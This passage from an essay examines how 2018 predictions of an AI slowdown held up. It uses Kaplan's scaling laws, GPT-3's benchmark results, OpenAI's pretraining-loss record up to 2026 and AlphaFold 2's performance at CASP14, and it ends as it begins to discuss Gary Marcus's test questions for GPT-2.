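| 175 billion | 1.60 | 5.0 | 30% lower |

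These values are only a rough guide to the real GPT-3, which trained on a different mixture of text and stopped well before convergence. But they show that how large an improvement looks depends on the measure, since the same improvement is a 30 percent fall in loss and a halving of perplexity.

The shape of a transformer had little effect on its performance. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. Most of the difference between good and bad transformers came from their size, their data and the computation used to train them. This makes it harder to attribute the progress of those years to clever design, at least after the transformer was invented.

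Data also had to grow. Returns diminished if either the model or the dataset grew while the other stayed fixed, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data. Piekniewski had been right to attach much the same condition to his claim in 2018. But he was wrong to think that only simulated games could supply enough data, because the web had more than enough text.

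Kaplan and colleagues accepted that the loss curve must flatten eventually, because loss cannot go below zero, but they saw no sign of flattening up to 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2 and of their largest model. For larger models the formula was a forecast, and it was much easier to check than most forecasts of the period because it gave a number.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" predicted that larger models would do better, but this was not an independent forecast. All ten of its authors also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, published four months later, and they may well have had early results from larger models when they made the prediction.

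### GPT-3's design and training

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept GPT-2's basic approach and enlarged nearly everything. They filtered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and added a larger version of WebText, English Wikipedia and two collections of books. The filtered web text came to 570 gigabytes, compared with 40 gigabytes for GPT-2. They trained the model on 300 billion tokens.

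Kaplan and colleagues counted about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every training token. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, GPT-3 would have needed about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 3,650 petaflop/s-days. The GPT-3 paper gives 3,640. Brown and colleagues put GPT-2 in the tens of petaflop/s-days. AlexNet, the network Piekniewski had used as his baseline, needed about 0.006, so GPT-3 took some 600,000 times as much computation.

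GPT-3 was larger than GPT-2 and was also trained on more and different text, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture as GPT-3. Comparing these models tests the effect of size better, because they differ in little besides the number of parameters and the computation needed to train them.

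"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports GPT-3's results on most tests with zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts. Zero-shot prompts contained no worked examples, one-shot prompts contained one, and few-shot prompts contained as many as would fit in the model's 2,048-token input, usually 10 to 100.

### What the larger model could do

Larger models did much better on tests of prediction and recall. LAMBADA tests prediction of the last word of a passage, chosen so that people can guess the word from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions, which the model had to answer from memory. The table shows few-shot scores for three of the models. Its last row comes from an experiment in which people tried to distinguish model-written news articles from articles by journalists.

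| Test | 1.3 billion parameters | 13 billion | 175 billion (GPT-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, correct | 57.0% | 81.3% | 86.4% |
| TriviaQA, correct | 32.1% | 57.5% | 71.2% |
| Natural Questions, correct | 9.7% | 21.0% | 29.9% |
| People's accuracy at spotting the model's news articles (50% is guessing) | 62% | 55% | 52% |

The previous best score on LAMBADA was 68.0 percent. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 71.2 percent, beating every system that had been trained specifically for the task and also answered without consulting documents. It scored 64.3 percent with only an instruction and 68.0 percent with one example. GPT-3 also did far better than GPT-2 on tasks where GPT-2 had been weak. It scored 14.6 percent on Natural Questions with only an instruction, compared with GPT-2's 4.1 percent, and 81.5 on CoQA, compared with 55.

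Arithmetic is the most striking case because the smaller models could hardly do it. Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random problems of each kind and gave them to the models in words. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80 percent of three-digit additions and 94 percent of three-digit subtractions. The 13-billion-parameter model got only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right, and fewer than one in ten of the harder problems. The difference in loss between the two models, calculated from the formula, is about 18 percent.

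GPT-3's accuracy dropped quickly with longer numbers, to about 25 percent for four digits and under 10 percent for five. A child who understands column addition does not fail like this. The pattern more closely resembles Marcus's 1997 finding that networks do well near their training examples and badly away from them. But GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums, since the researchers found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in its training text. Many of its wrong answers also came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

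In the news experiment, GPT-3 wrote an article of about 200 words for each of 25 real news titles and subtitles. Around 80 American participants per model judged whether a person or a machine had written each article. They were right 86 percent of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model and 52 percent of the time about GPT-3's, which is barely better than chance. The participants judged the style and plausibility of short texts, so the experiment is evidence of fluency but not of accuracy.

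### Where size did not help

Some of GPT-3's scores stayed near chance. In the Word-in-Context test, a program decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent when given examples, and guessing would give 50. In ANLI, a program decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and people wrote the questions to fool language models. All the models smaller than GPT-3 scored about 33 percent, which is chance, and GPT-3 reached 40 percent on the third and hardest round. GPT-3 also did badly on RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese pupils. It scored 47 percent on the high-school questions, compared with 90 percent for the best specially trained system.

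Brown and colleagues noticed that several of these tasks require comparing two pieces of text. They suspected a flaw in the design, because a GPT model processes text only from left to right and cannot use the second piece when interpreting the first. If so, a different network might have fixed the problem with less computation than a bigger one. Models trained for specific tasks were much more efficient on these benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, which had about one five-hundredth as many parameters and was trained for each task, scored 69.0, and the best specially trained system scored 89.0.

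The training data covered much of the web, so it might also have included test questions and their answers. OpenAI had tried to remove such overlaps before training, but a bug in the filter let some through, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues instead searched each test for runs of words that also occurred in the training text, removed every suspect question and scored the model again on the rest.

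In a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half the questions were flagged as possible overlaps with the training text, yet most scores hardly changed when those questions were removed. LAMBADA had real overlaps, but the score on its clean questions was within half a percentage point of the score on the full set. The team put asterisks on two common-sense tests where the score fell by about three points. It left out five of the eight language-modelling datasets from the GPT-2 paper because the training text contained almost all of their content. This method would miss a paraphrased question, so it cannot fully rule out contamination. But leaked answers seem unlikely to explain the steady rise in scores from model to model, or the results on sums that the researchers had generated at random.

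### The case for diminishing returns

A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that scaling no longer improved models enough to justify the added computation. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a formula for loss against computation, with an exponent of only 0.050. By this formula, ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the computation.

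The measured gains were, if anything, a little smaller. GPT-3's loss showed little or no deviation from the compute curve, which had an exponent of 0.048. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of old newspaper text and one of the few datasets on which both GPT papers reported results, perplexity fell from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3. This means loss fell from 3.58 to 3.02, or 16 percent, about half of what the parameter formula predicts for web text. Part of this gap is expected, because Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss is higher by a roughly constant amount on unfamiliar kinds of text, which makes the percentage improvement smaller.

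So returns were diminishing in the ordinary sense that each further improvement required a larger increase in scale than the last. They had been diminishing even in the years when nobody doubted that deep learning was advancing. Piekniewski had asked whether models a thousand times larger were a thousand times as capable. Scaling had never met that standard, because a power law with a small exponent gives far less than proportional returns at any size.

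There is a strong reply to sceptics who doubt that small reductions in loss are worth having. Some of the translations, answers and drafts that people pay for went from useless to usable over a range in which the loss fell by a fifth. Because most tokens are easy to predict, a small fall in the average loss can come from a large improvement on the few that require knowing a date or adding two numbers.

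GPT-3 also did these things without the thousands of labelled examples that a new language task had usually required. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described the ability to do untrained tasks from few or no examples as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. The report reproduced OpenAI's chart of average accuracy over 42 benchmarks, which shows few-shot scores rising faster with model size than zero-shot scores. Brown and colleagues had warned against treating that average as a rigorous measure, but the pattern also holds for most of the individual tests. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, and several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

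OpenAI also used its computation inefficiently. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any increase in computation for larger models and comparatively little for more text. In its 2022 Chinchilla study, DeepMind concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced much of the disagreement to the small scale of the original experiments and the omission of the parameters that represent the vocabulary. The same computation could therefore have produced a better model than GPT-3, and the gains people saw in 2020 were smaller than the method could give.

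These results don't refute Pesenti's claim that more computation still helped but was becoming too expensive. The scaling laws support both parts of that claim. GPT-3 showed only that the financial limit he predicted was further off, since at least one company could still afford another large increase in scale.

### The ImageNet chart

In late 2019 Piekniewski repeated his argument with newer figures. He compared OpenAI's chart of training computation with a chart of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of pictures for which a program's single best guess matches the label. He took computation to have grown some 10,000-fold since 2015, while accuracy, he wrote, "had barely moved". He granted that top-1 accuracy was probably not the best measure but still found the contrast striking.

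The two charts cover different programs. OpenAI's chart tracks the largest training runs of any kind, and by 2017 the largest were for programs that played board games. Nobody had trained an image classifier with 10,000 times the computation used in 2015 and found that it did no better.

Accuracy also understates progress when scores are already high. Microsoft's ResNet got about 81 percent of the pictures right in 2015, and in November 2019 a Google system called Noisy Student got about 87 percent. That six-point gain in four years eliminated about a third of the mistakes, because the share of wrong answers fell from 19 percent to 13.

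Accuracy kept rising. According to the AI Index, a system from Google reached 90.2 percent in January 2021, or about one mistake in ten pictures, compared with four in ten at the end of 2012. The report linked the recent gains to training on extra data, such as Instagram photographs, before training on ImageNet itself. This is as consistent with Piekniewski's condition about data as with the case for scaling, because larger networks had been running short of pictures and improved again once they had more.

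He also argued that the cost of electricity would keep training expensive. Chips were still gaining transistors, but the computation they could do per unit of energy was improving more slowly, so a model that took millions of dollars' worth of power to train would continue to cost about that much. This argument about price is similar to Pesenti's, and GPT-3's scores don't contradict it.

The claim that more computation no longer improves results much was wrong about deep learning in general, and wrong by a wide margin in language. It was fair for ImageNet in mid-2018, where models had little room left to improve. Piekniewski wrongly extrapolated from ImageNet to tasks with much more room for improvement. He had noticed that machine translation was improving with larger models, but he gave this little weight.

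### OpenAI's record of loss up to 2026

More than six years after GPT-3, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to use this number when they agree on limits to the pace of development. OpenAI tested the models on its own program code, which was not in their training data, so the values cannot be compared with the 2020 figures for web pages.

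Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second. If computation had grown steadily, a power law would have made the yearly drops in loss shrink slowly rather than increase.

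The flat stretch is the closest the record comes to the stall that sceptics described in 2018. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The scores would have roughly supported a claim in 2025 that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at prediction.

The chart plots loss against date rather than training computation, so it doesn't directly show whether more computation had stopped helping. Raschka, who takes the chart as proof that this stage of training has not plateaued, would have liked to see loss plotted against computation. The exception in the flat years was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly lower loss, as expected from the scaling laws. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggested that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale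 up this stage of training, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the loss stayed flat because OpenAI had trouble carrying out larger runs, and the later steep drop was partly catching up.

The bend may also be partly due to how the loss was measured. OpenAI changed the way its models cut text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the average loss per token, and the sample of test code is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact and objected that newer models train on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov checked a related point on 19 models with public parameters and found that the type of test text, such as code or web pages, made little difference to the results. This weakens the objection about code, although OpenAI's models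 could behave differently. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's loss has been falling as well.

Better data may explain a good part of any fall in loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a typical model design and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained them in different combinations. Better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much computation, and better model designs had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Their largest runs used about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's computation, so the figures may not hold for commercial models. But they are a reason not to credit every improvement since GPT-2 to size, including the improvement from GPT-2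 to GPT-3, which was also trained on a different mixture of text.

Meanwhile, models became much more capable even when their loss stayed the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compared two OpenAI models with about the same loss, GPT-4o and o3, whose capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Ivanov estimated that among public models of equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of the best public models overall.

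This complicates the test that GPT-3 seemed to settle. In 2020 a lower loss and new abilities arrived together, and the scaling laws made loss look like the natural measure of what more computation achieves. By 2025 companies were also using computation for reinforcement learning, which the loss figures leave out, so a flat loss curve no longer meant that more computation had stopped improving models. To show that it had, a sceptic would need to plot results against all the computation used to train a model, which neither OpenAI's chart nor Piekniewski's did.

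## AlphaFold 2 as a test of the claim that DeepMind's methods were useful only in games

In 2018 DeepMind was best known for programs that played games. Two of them, AlphaGo Zero and its more general successor AlphaZero, learned by playing against themselves, a form of reinforcement learning. Piekniewski argued that such programs had no real-world applications because they need huge amounts of data and spend much of their computation simulating it. A computer can play millions of games of Go against itself because the rules are short and exact, but nobody has an equally exact simulator of a street or a living cell.

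Piekniewski also complained more broadly that DeepMind's results were apparently less practical than people had expected, and that according to some articles even Google did not know what to do with the laboratory. This was an exaggeration. deeplearning.ai's *DeepMind Results Raise Questions* pointed out that DeepMind's work had helped Google's data centres and Android devices run more efficiently. But lower power consumption was a modest achievement for such a famous laboratory. AlphaFold 2 was a much harder test of the complaint, because it addressed a problem that biologists had worked on for half a century.

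### The problem of protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape, which strongly affects what the protein can do in a cell. Experiments by Christian Anfinsen in 1961 showed that the order of the amino acids determines the shape, so it should be possible to calculate the shape from the sequence. This would be very useful, because biologists can read sequences cheaply and already have billions of them, whereas measuring one structure can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of different proteins with a measured structure at around 100,000.

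One way to predict a protein's structure is to simulate the forces between its atoms until the chain settles. According to Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, this had worked only for small proteins of about 10 to 80 amino acids. Searching the possible shapes of a chain of 100 amino acids at random would take about 10⁵² years, although real proteins usually fold in milliseconds to seconds.

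Protein structure prediction presented the obstacle that Piekniewski had described, since there was no fast and accurate simulator to produce training data. DeepMind instead trained AlphaFold 2 on structures that biologists had already measured.

### How CASP tests predictions

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but some of them may have already known the structures they claimed to predict. John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists started CASP in 1994 to rule this out. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who were among the assessors in 2020, describe the procedure in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have not yet released, and in some cases have not finished measuring. Competing groups get the sequences and typically have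 three weeks to return their predictions. Outside assessors, who know the groups only by number, then compare the predictions with the measured structures.

CASP avoids two weaknesses in the evidence about GPT-3. OpenAI chose GPT-3's benchmarks and did most of the scoring, and it had to search the training text for leaked answers. At CASP, people outside the competing groups choose the proteins and judge the results, and the correct structures are not yet public when the groups submit their predictions. The test dates are also fixed, so a company can't wait for a favourable moment.

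The main score is GDT, the global distance test, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and compares the position of one particular carbon atom in each amino acid. It works out what percentage of these atoms are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of the right place, and averages the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. A prediction for a protein of 200 amino acids might turn out like this:

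| Distance from the measured position | Amino acids within that distance | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Å | 110 | 55 |
| 2 Å | 150 | 75 |
| 4 Å | 180 | 90 |
| 8 Å | 192 | 96 |

The GDT is (55 + 75 + 90 + 96) / 4 = 79. The remaining eight amino acids are more than 8 Å out of place, and the score would be the same whether they were out by 9 Å or 90. A model that is mostly right can therefore still score well despite a badly placed loose end. In Lupas and colleagues' rough guide, a score around 20 is close to random and one around 50 means the overall fold is right. Above 80 the details increasingly match, and above 95 a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

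### From CASP13 to CASP14

Overall progress at CASP largely stopped after the fifth round, in 2002, and did not resume until the twelfth, in 2016. Some researchers began to wonder whether anyone would ever solve the problem. Deep learning and better statistics for comparing related proteins ended the standstill.

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 and won CASP13, whose organisers announced the results that December, about six months after Piekniewski's post. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a researcher who had also entered, wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that the first AlphaFold had finished comfortably ahead of the runner-up on proteins with new folds. But AlphaFold produced the best prediction for only about a third of the targets, and Lupas and colleagues considered its performance "more incremental than transformational". The result showed that DeepMind could compete outside games, but most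 of AlphaFold's predictions for hard proteins were too rough for work that depends on the positions of individual atoms.

AlphaFold 2 was a completely different program from its predecessor, and the improvement was far larger. The table uses figures from Bouatta and colleagues. "Free modelling" targets, the hardest category, are proteins with no detectable relative of known structure.

| Round | Entry | Median GDT, all targets | Median GDT, free modelling |
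|---|---|---|---|
| CASP12 (2016) | Best group | | about 40 |
| CASP13 (2018) | First AlphaFold | 68.5 | 58.9 |
| CASP14 (2020) | AlphaFold 2 | 92.4 | 87 |

CASP also ranks groups by z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a prediction beats the average for that protein. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives AlphaFold 2 a total z-score of 244.0, compared with 92.1 for the next group, led by David Baker. The assessors found the targets the most difficult so far, judging by how little they resembled known structures, according to the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a report by a doctoral student who attended the conference.

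Estimates of AlphaFold 2's typical error depend on how it is calculated. Jumper and colleagues give a median of 0.96 Å for the backbone, the main chain of the protein, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best group. These medians leave out the worst-fitting 5 percent of each protein. The Oxford report gives an average error of 3.8 Å, but a few bad predictions can raise an average considerably. In *No, DeepMind has not solved protein folding* (Occam's Typewriter, 2020), the structural biologist Stephen Curry questioned how the accuracy figure was obtained. The comparison between groups is more reliable than any single estimate because every group's error is calculated the same way.

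At a meeting in August 2020, before the groups' names were revealed, the assessor Nick Grishin remarked that group 427, which was AlphaFold 2, had scored so well that it was either close to solving the problem or had somehow cheated. Lupas and colleagues suggested a check. For almost ten years they had been unable to work out the structure of a protein in a microbe's cell membrane from their X-ray data. Doing so requires a starting model that is already close to correct. Group 427's model worked, while the models from other groups had too many local errors. Group 427 could not have got this result by cheating, because nobody had the structure yet.

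Five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of the proteins normally form part of a complex with other chains, which help hold them in shape, and AlphaFold 2 had trained only on single chains. Laboratories had measured the other two in solution by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). NMR structures are often less exact than those from crystals, and some proteins in solution don't keep a single shape. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes a reanalysis of three NMR targets. For two of them, AlphaFold 2's models fitted the raw measurements at least as well as the official structures did. The model fitted worse for the third protein, which was highly mobile. So a low score against an NMR structure sometimes reflects an error in the measured structure.

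AlQuraishi knew the field well and had reason to be disappointed, because he had built a rival program and AlphaFold 2 made part of his research obsolete. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he wrote that it had given the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, and that he had never expected to see a scientific advance so rapid. After CASP13 he had expected a median GDT between 70 and 90 by 2022, and scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s. AlQuraishi was enthusiastic about deep learning and still underestimated it by most of a decade, so the people forecasting an AI winter were not the only ones who were too pessimistic.

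### How AlphaFold 2 works

The program starts by searching databases for related proteins in other organisms. The largest of these databases covers more than two billion sequences. The program then lines up the related proteins' sequences in a table, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain.

The evolution of related proteins gives clues about their shape. Suppose a positively charged amino acid sits next to a negatively charged one in the folded protein, and their attraction holds two parts of the chain together. If a mutation reverses the first charge, the protein may no longer fold unless the second reverses too. Over many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. When two distant columns of the table change together, the positions they represent are probably close in the folded protein.

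The first main part of the network, the Evoformer, works on this table and a second one with an entry for every pair of positions. Like the transformers behind GPT-3, it uses attention to give more weight to the relevant parts of its input, which here are sequences and positions. It uses each table to update the other in 48 successive blocks, so a better guess about which positions are close can change how much weight each sequence gets, and those weights can change the guess. The Evoformer also updates the entry for each pair using the entries that link both positions to a third. The three positions form a triangle, which limits the possible distances between them. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A cannot be 20 Å from C.

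The second main part, the structure module, turns the result into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece that can move and turn freely. All the pieces begin at the same point, facing the same way, and the network shifts them over several rounds until they form a structure. At first it ignores the requirement that neighbouring pieces join into a chain, so different regions can take shape at once without obstructing each other. The whole network then runs again with its own output as an extra input. Finally, a conventional physics program adjusts the chemical bonds, which makes the structure more realistic but no more accurate by GDT.

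DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had released by 30 April 2018, two years before CASP14. Training adjusted every part of the network together to reduce the error in the final coordinates. In the first AlphaFold and most of its rivals, a network predicted the distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure then tried to build a shape that matched them. The predicted distances could be inconsistent with each other, and the network could not learn from errors made in the later step.

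DeepMind also used protein sequences whose structures nobody had measured. A trained network predicted structures for about 350,000 of these sequences, and the team then trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of the confident predictions and measured structures. This resembles self-play a little, since the program produces some of its own training data. But Jumper and colleagues report that the design reaches high accuracy when trained on measured structures alone, and that adding the predictions improves it further.

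AlphaFold 2's final training run took about eleven days on 128 processor cores. AlQuraishi considered this a lot of computation by academic standards but unsurprising for such a problem. AlphaFold 2 is therefore weak evidence about scaling, because its success came far more from a new design than from exceptional computation.

### Learning and built-in knowledge

People who think deep learning can solve hard problems by itself and people who think it needs built-in knowledge can both point to AlphaFold 2. Biologists supplied much of the knowledge, having worked out that related sequences reveal which positions touch and spent decades measuring protein structures. The designers also built geometry into the network, through the triangle updates and calculations in the structure module that give the same shape whichever way the protein is turned. In a test that removed two large collections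 of sequences, many from microbes in soil and seawater, the average score fell by 6.1 GDT points.

Yet AlphaFold 2 learned much that experts had needed to specify in earlier programs. Those programs summarised related protein sequences with a statistical formula and gave the summary to a network, while AlphaFold 2 works from the sequences themselves. Its predicted structures include hydrogen bonds, the weak links that hold many folds together, although it was given no rule for scoring them. Bouatta and colleagues describe its refinement of structures as purely geometrical, whereas most earlier methods had relied on physics.

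AlphaFold 2 also included new machine learning. When Bouatta and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no other method that had meaningfully applied this kind of network, which treats a molecule the same way however it is rotated, to molecules with thousands of atoms. This makes it hard to agree with Brooks, who wrote that AlphaFold did not advance AI or machine learning at all.

The knowledge built into AlphaFold 2 resembles the assumption in image networks like AlexNet that neighbouring pixels belong together, which has been part of deep learning from the start. None of it takes the form of explicit rules operating on symbols, as Marcus had asked for. AlphaFold 2 supports the view that a network learns more from limited data when its design fits the problem, but it does not directly support the view that deep learning needs a separate system for reasoning.

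### Whether users can tell good predictions from bad

In his scorecard of 1 January 2021, Brooks wrote that AlphaFold was very good in some cases and very poor in others, and that "you don't know which" without already having the answer. If this were true, biologists could hardly use AlphaFold, because they would have to measure every structure anyway.

AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the predicted distances from that amino acid to nearby atoms match the real ones. A small part of the network learns to make this estimate during training by comparing predictions with measured structures. For a new protein, the user gets the score together with the predicted structure.

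Jumper and colleagues checked the scores on 10,795 protein chains whose structures had come out after the training data. The best-fitting line was:

true accuracy = 0.997 × confidence − 1.17

The confidence scores were almost exactly right on average. A chain with a confidence of 90 would have an average true accuracy of about 89, and one with a confidence of 50 would have about 49. The scores were less exact for individual proteins, because the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.76, which means confidence accounted for a little under 60 percent of the variation in accuracy.

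This is strong evidence against Brooks's objection, although the figures appeared six months after he made it. He could have known the scores existed, since AlQuraishi had written about them in December 2020. AlQuraishi said they seemed reliable enough to have alerted the team to a poor prediction for a coronavirus protein, but that nobody outside DeepMind could yet be sure of their reliability. Finding few related proteins in the initial search is also a warning to users, because accuracy drops sharply with fewer than about 30 related sequences.

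*Fold or flop* (2026) stresses that the scores measure only local accuracy. If a protein has two compact parts joined by a flexible link, a prediction can get each part right but their relative positions wrong. Bouatta and colleagues give the example of EGFR, a human protein that receives growth signals. AlphaFold 2 predicted its separate parts with high confidence but not their arrangement. After CASP14, DeepMind added a second score for the structure as a whole, and its correlation with the true value was 0.85.

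DeepMind has since used AlphaFold 2 to predict so many structures that biologists need its confidence scores to tell which parts are likely to be reliable. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021), a companion paper, covered 98.5 percent of human proteins, and the public database now holds more than 200 million predictions. Many of these contain regions of low confidence, so biologists can rely on far fewer than 200 million structures in full.

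### Complexes, folding and drugs since 2020

The announcement that DeepMind had "solved" protein folding caused an argument, largely because "protein folding" can refer to several problems. AlQuraishi distinguished predicting the shape of a single protein from predicting how several proteins fit together, what other shapes a protein can take, and how it moves from an open chain to its final form. He thought AlphaFold 2 had solved the first problem for ordinary single chains, given a list of related sequences. He expected predicting how proteins fit together to need a lot of engineering but no new scientific idea.

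His expectation about complexes has held up well. In May 2024 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to each other and to DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. For interactions between proteins and other types of molecule, DeepMind reported an improvement in accuracy of at least 50 percent over existing methods. Laboratories can now use AlphaFold 3 through DeepMind's public server without running the software themselves. *Characterization of the Mos10 (Vps60) ESCRT-III complex* (2026), for instance, uses predictions for two yeast proteins generated on the server in July 2025. It reports their confidence scores, since predictions of complexes can still be wrong.

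The folding process remains unsolved. AlphaFold 2 produces intermediate structures as it calculates, but these need not resemble what a real chain does. AlQuraishi considered the folding process a much harder problem, partly because there are almost no experimental data to train or test on. He would not guess whether solving it would take five years or a hundred.

Bouatta and colleagues raised a related doubt about mutations. A single changed amino acid can disable a protein, yet it hardly alters the table of related sequences, so AlphaFold 2 may still predict the original shape. Even with a correct shape, a biologist can be uncertain about what a protein does, as Chemistry World noted in *Predicting protein structure doesn’t necessarily say much about function*.

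Brooks doubted that AlphaFold would revolutionise drug discovery without a lot more work, if it ever did, and AlQuraishi was also cautious. Most of the cost of a new drug comes later, in finding out what it does in the body, and even instant protein structures would not change that. Chemists also need to see a protein with a drug molecule attached, often to within a fraction of an ångström, but AlphaFold 2 predicted only the protein's structure. AlphaFold 3 has reduced this limitation by predicting the two together. It has not shortened clinical trials, so Brooks's doubt is still reasonable in 2026.

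Experimental biologists benefited much sooner. According to the Oxford report, Henning Tidow's group had spent about two years on a bacterial membrane protein before solving its structure within hours at CASP14 with DeepMind's model. Another group compared its measured structure with the prediction and found a mistake in its own interpretation. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a 2025 review, credits the breakthrough for the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry awarded to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team. They shared half of the prize, and the other half went to David Baker, the runner-up at CASP14, for designing new proteins by computer.

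### What remains of Piekniewski's claim

AlphaFold 2 showed that DeepMind's work was useful outside games and that the laboratory was still producing striking results. Piekniewski (2020), in *AI Update, Late 2020*, conceded only "some progress" on protein folding, which greatly understates a result that the CASP assessors called astounding. DeepMind was already preparing for CASP13 when Piekniewski complained about the laboratory in 2018.

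Piekniewski's narrower argument about simulated data needs a different test, because no published version of AlphaFold up to 2021 used reinforcement learning. Google's high-altitude balloons provide a better one. They carried internet equipment and could steer only by rising or sinking into different winds. Google trained a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator, then flew it for 2,884 hours between December 2019 and January 2020. Clark (2020) reports in *Import AI 226* that balloons with the new controller stayed in range of their base stations 79 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the alternative. The simulator ran about 200 times more slowly than a standard one for video games, so Piekniewski was right that realistic simulation takes a lot of computation, but wrong that this ruled out real uses.

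He was also right that these methods need a lot of data. The protein data existed because thousands of biologists had spent decades and billions of dollars of public money collecting them, and few sciences have an archive like that. Bouatta and colleagues questioned whether the same approach would work for RNA, a molecule related to DNA, for which there are far fewer measured structures.

It is therefore still plausible that DeepMind's methods are useful mainly for problems that resemble games. Bouatta and colleagues point out that protein structure prediction resembles Go in having a vast number of possibilities, a clear score and plenty of data. AlQuraishi expected DeepMind to look for more problems of this kind and thought it would have less of an advantage where the hard part is deciding what to ask. He attributed DeepMind's success partly to organisation, because its experienced staff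 worked full time on one goal while university groups trained students and competed for credit. On this view, DeepMind mainly carried over from games a way of choosing and approaching problems.

AlphaFold 2 only predicts protein structures, and most of what people want from general intelligence has no score like GDT. Its success also doesn't carry over to driving, because a car in traffic has to act at once, even when its software's predictions have low confidence.

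AlphaFold 2 is least informative about investment. DeepMind gives away the database and the code, and Brooks noted at the start of 2021 that the company was losing most of a billion dollars a year. An investor in 2020 could have been impressed by the result and still concluded that AI research was unprofitable.

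## Gary Marcus's test questions, from GPT-2 to later models

Marcus's ten limits of 2018 are general enough that a critic and a supporter can disagree about whether the same model still has them. In late 2019 he began giving GPT-2 short questions that almost any adult can answer and publishing its mistakes. This was easier to check, because anyone with access to a new model could ask it the same questions straight away, whereas readers had to wait years to check most of Brooks's dated predictions. Many people tried Marcus's questions on new models, then disagreed about what a right answer proved.

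### The questions for GPT-2

Marcus explained his reasoning in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He treated GPT-2 as an experiment on an old dispute about the mind. Empiricists such as John Locke thought people learn almost everything from experience, while nativists such as Immanuel Kant and the linguist Noam Chomsky thought the mind starts with some built-in structure, such as a grammar or a concept of space. GPT-2 had no built-in grammar or concepts, only a general-purpose network and its training text, so if it understood language, that would be strong evidence for the empiricists.

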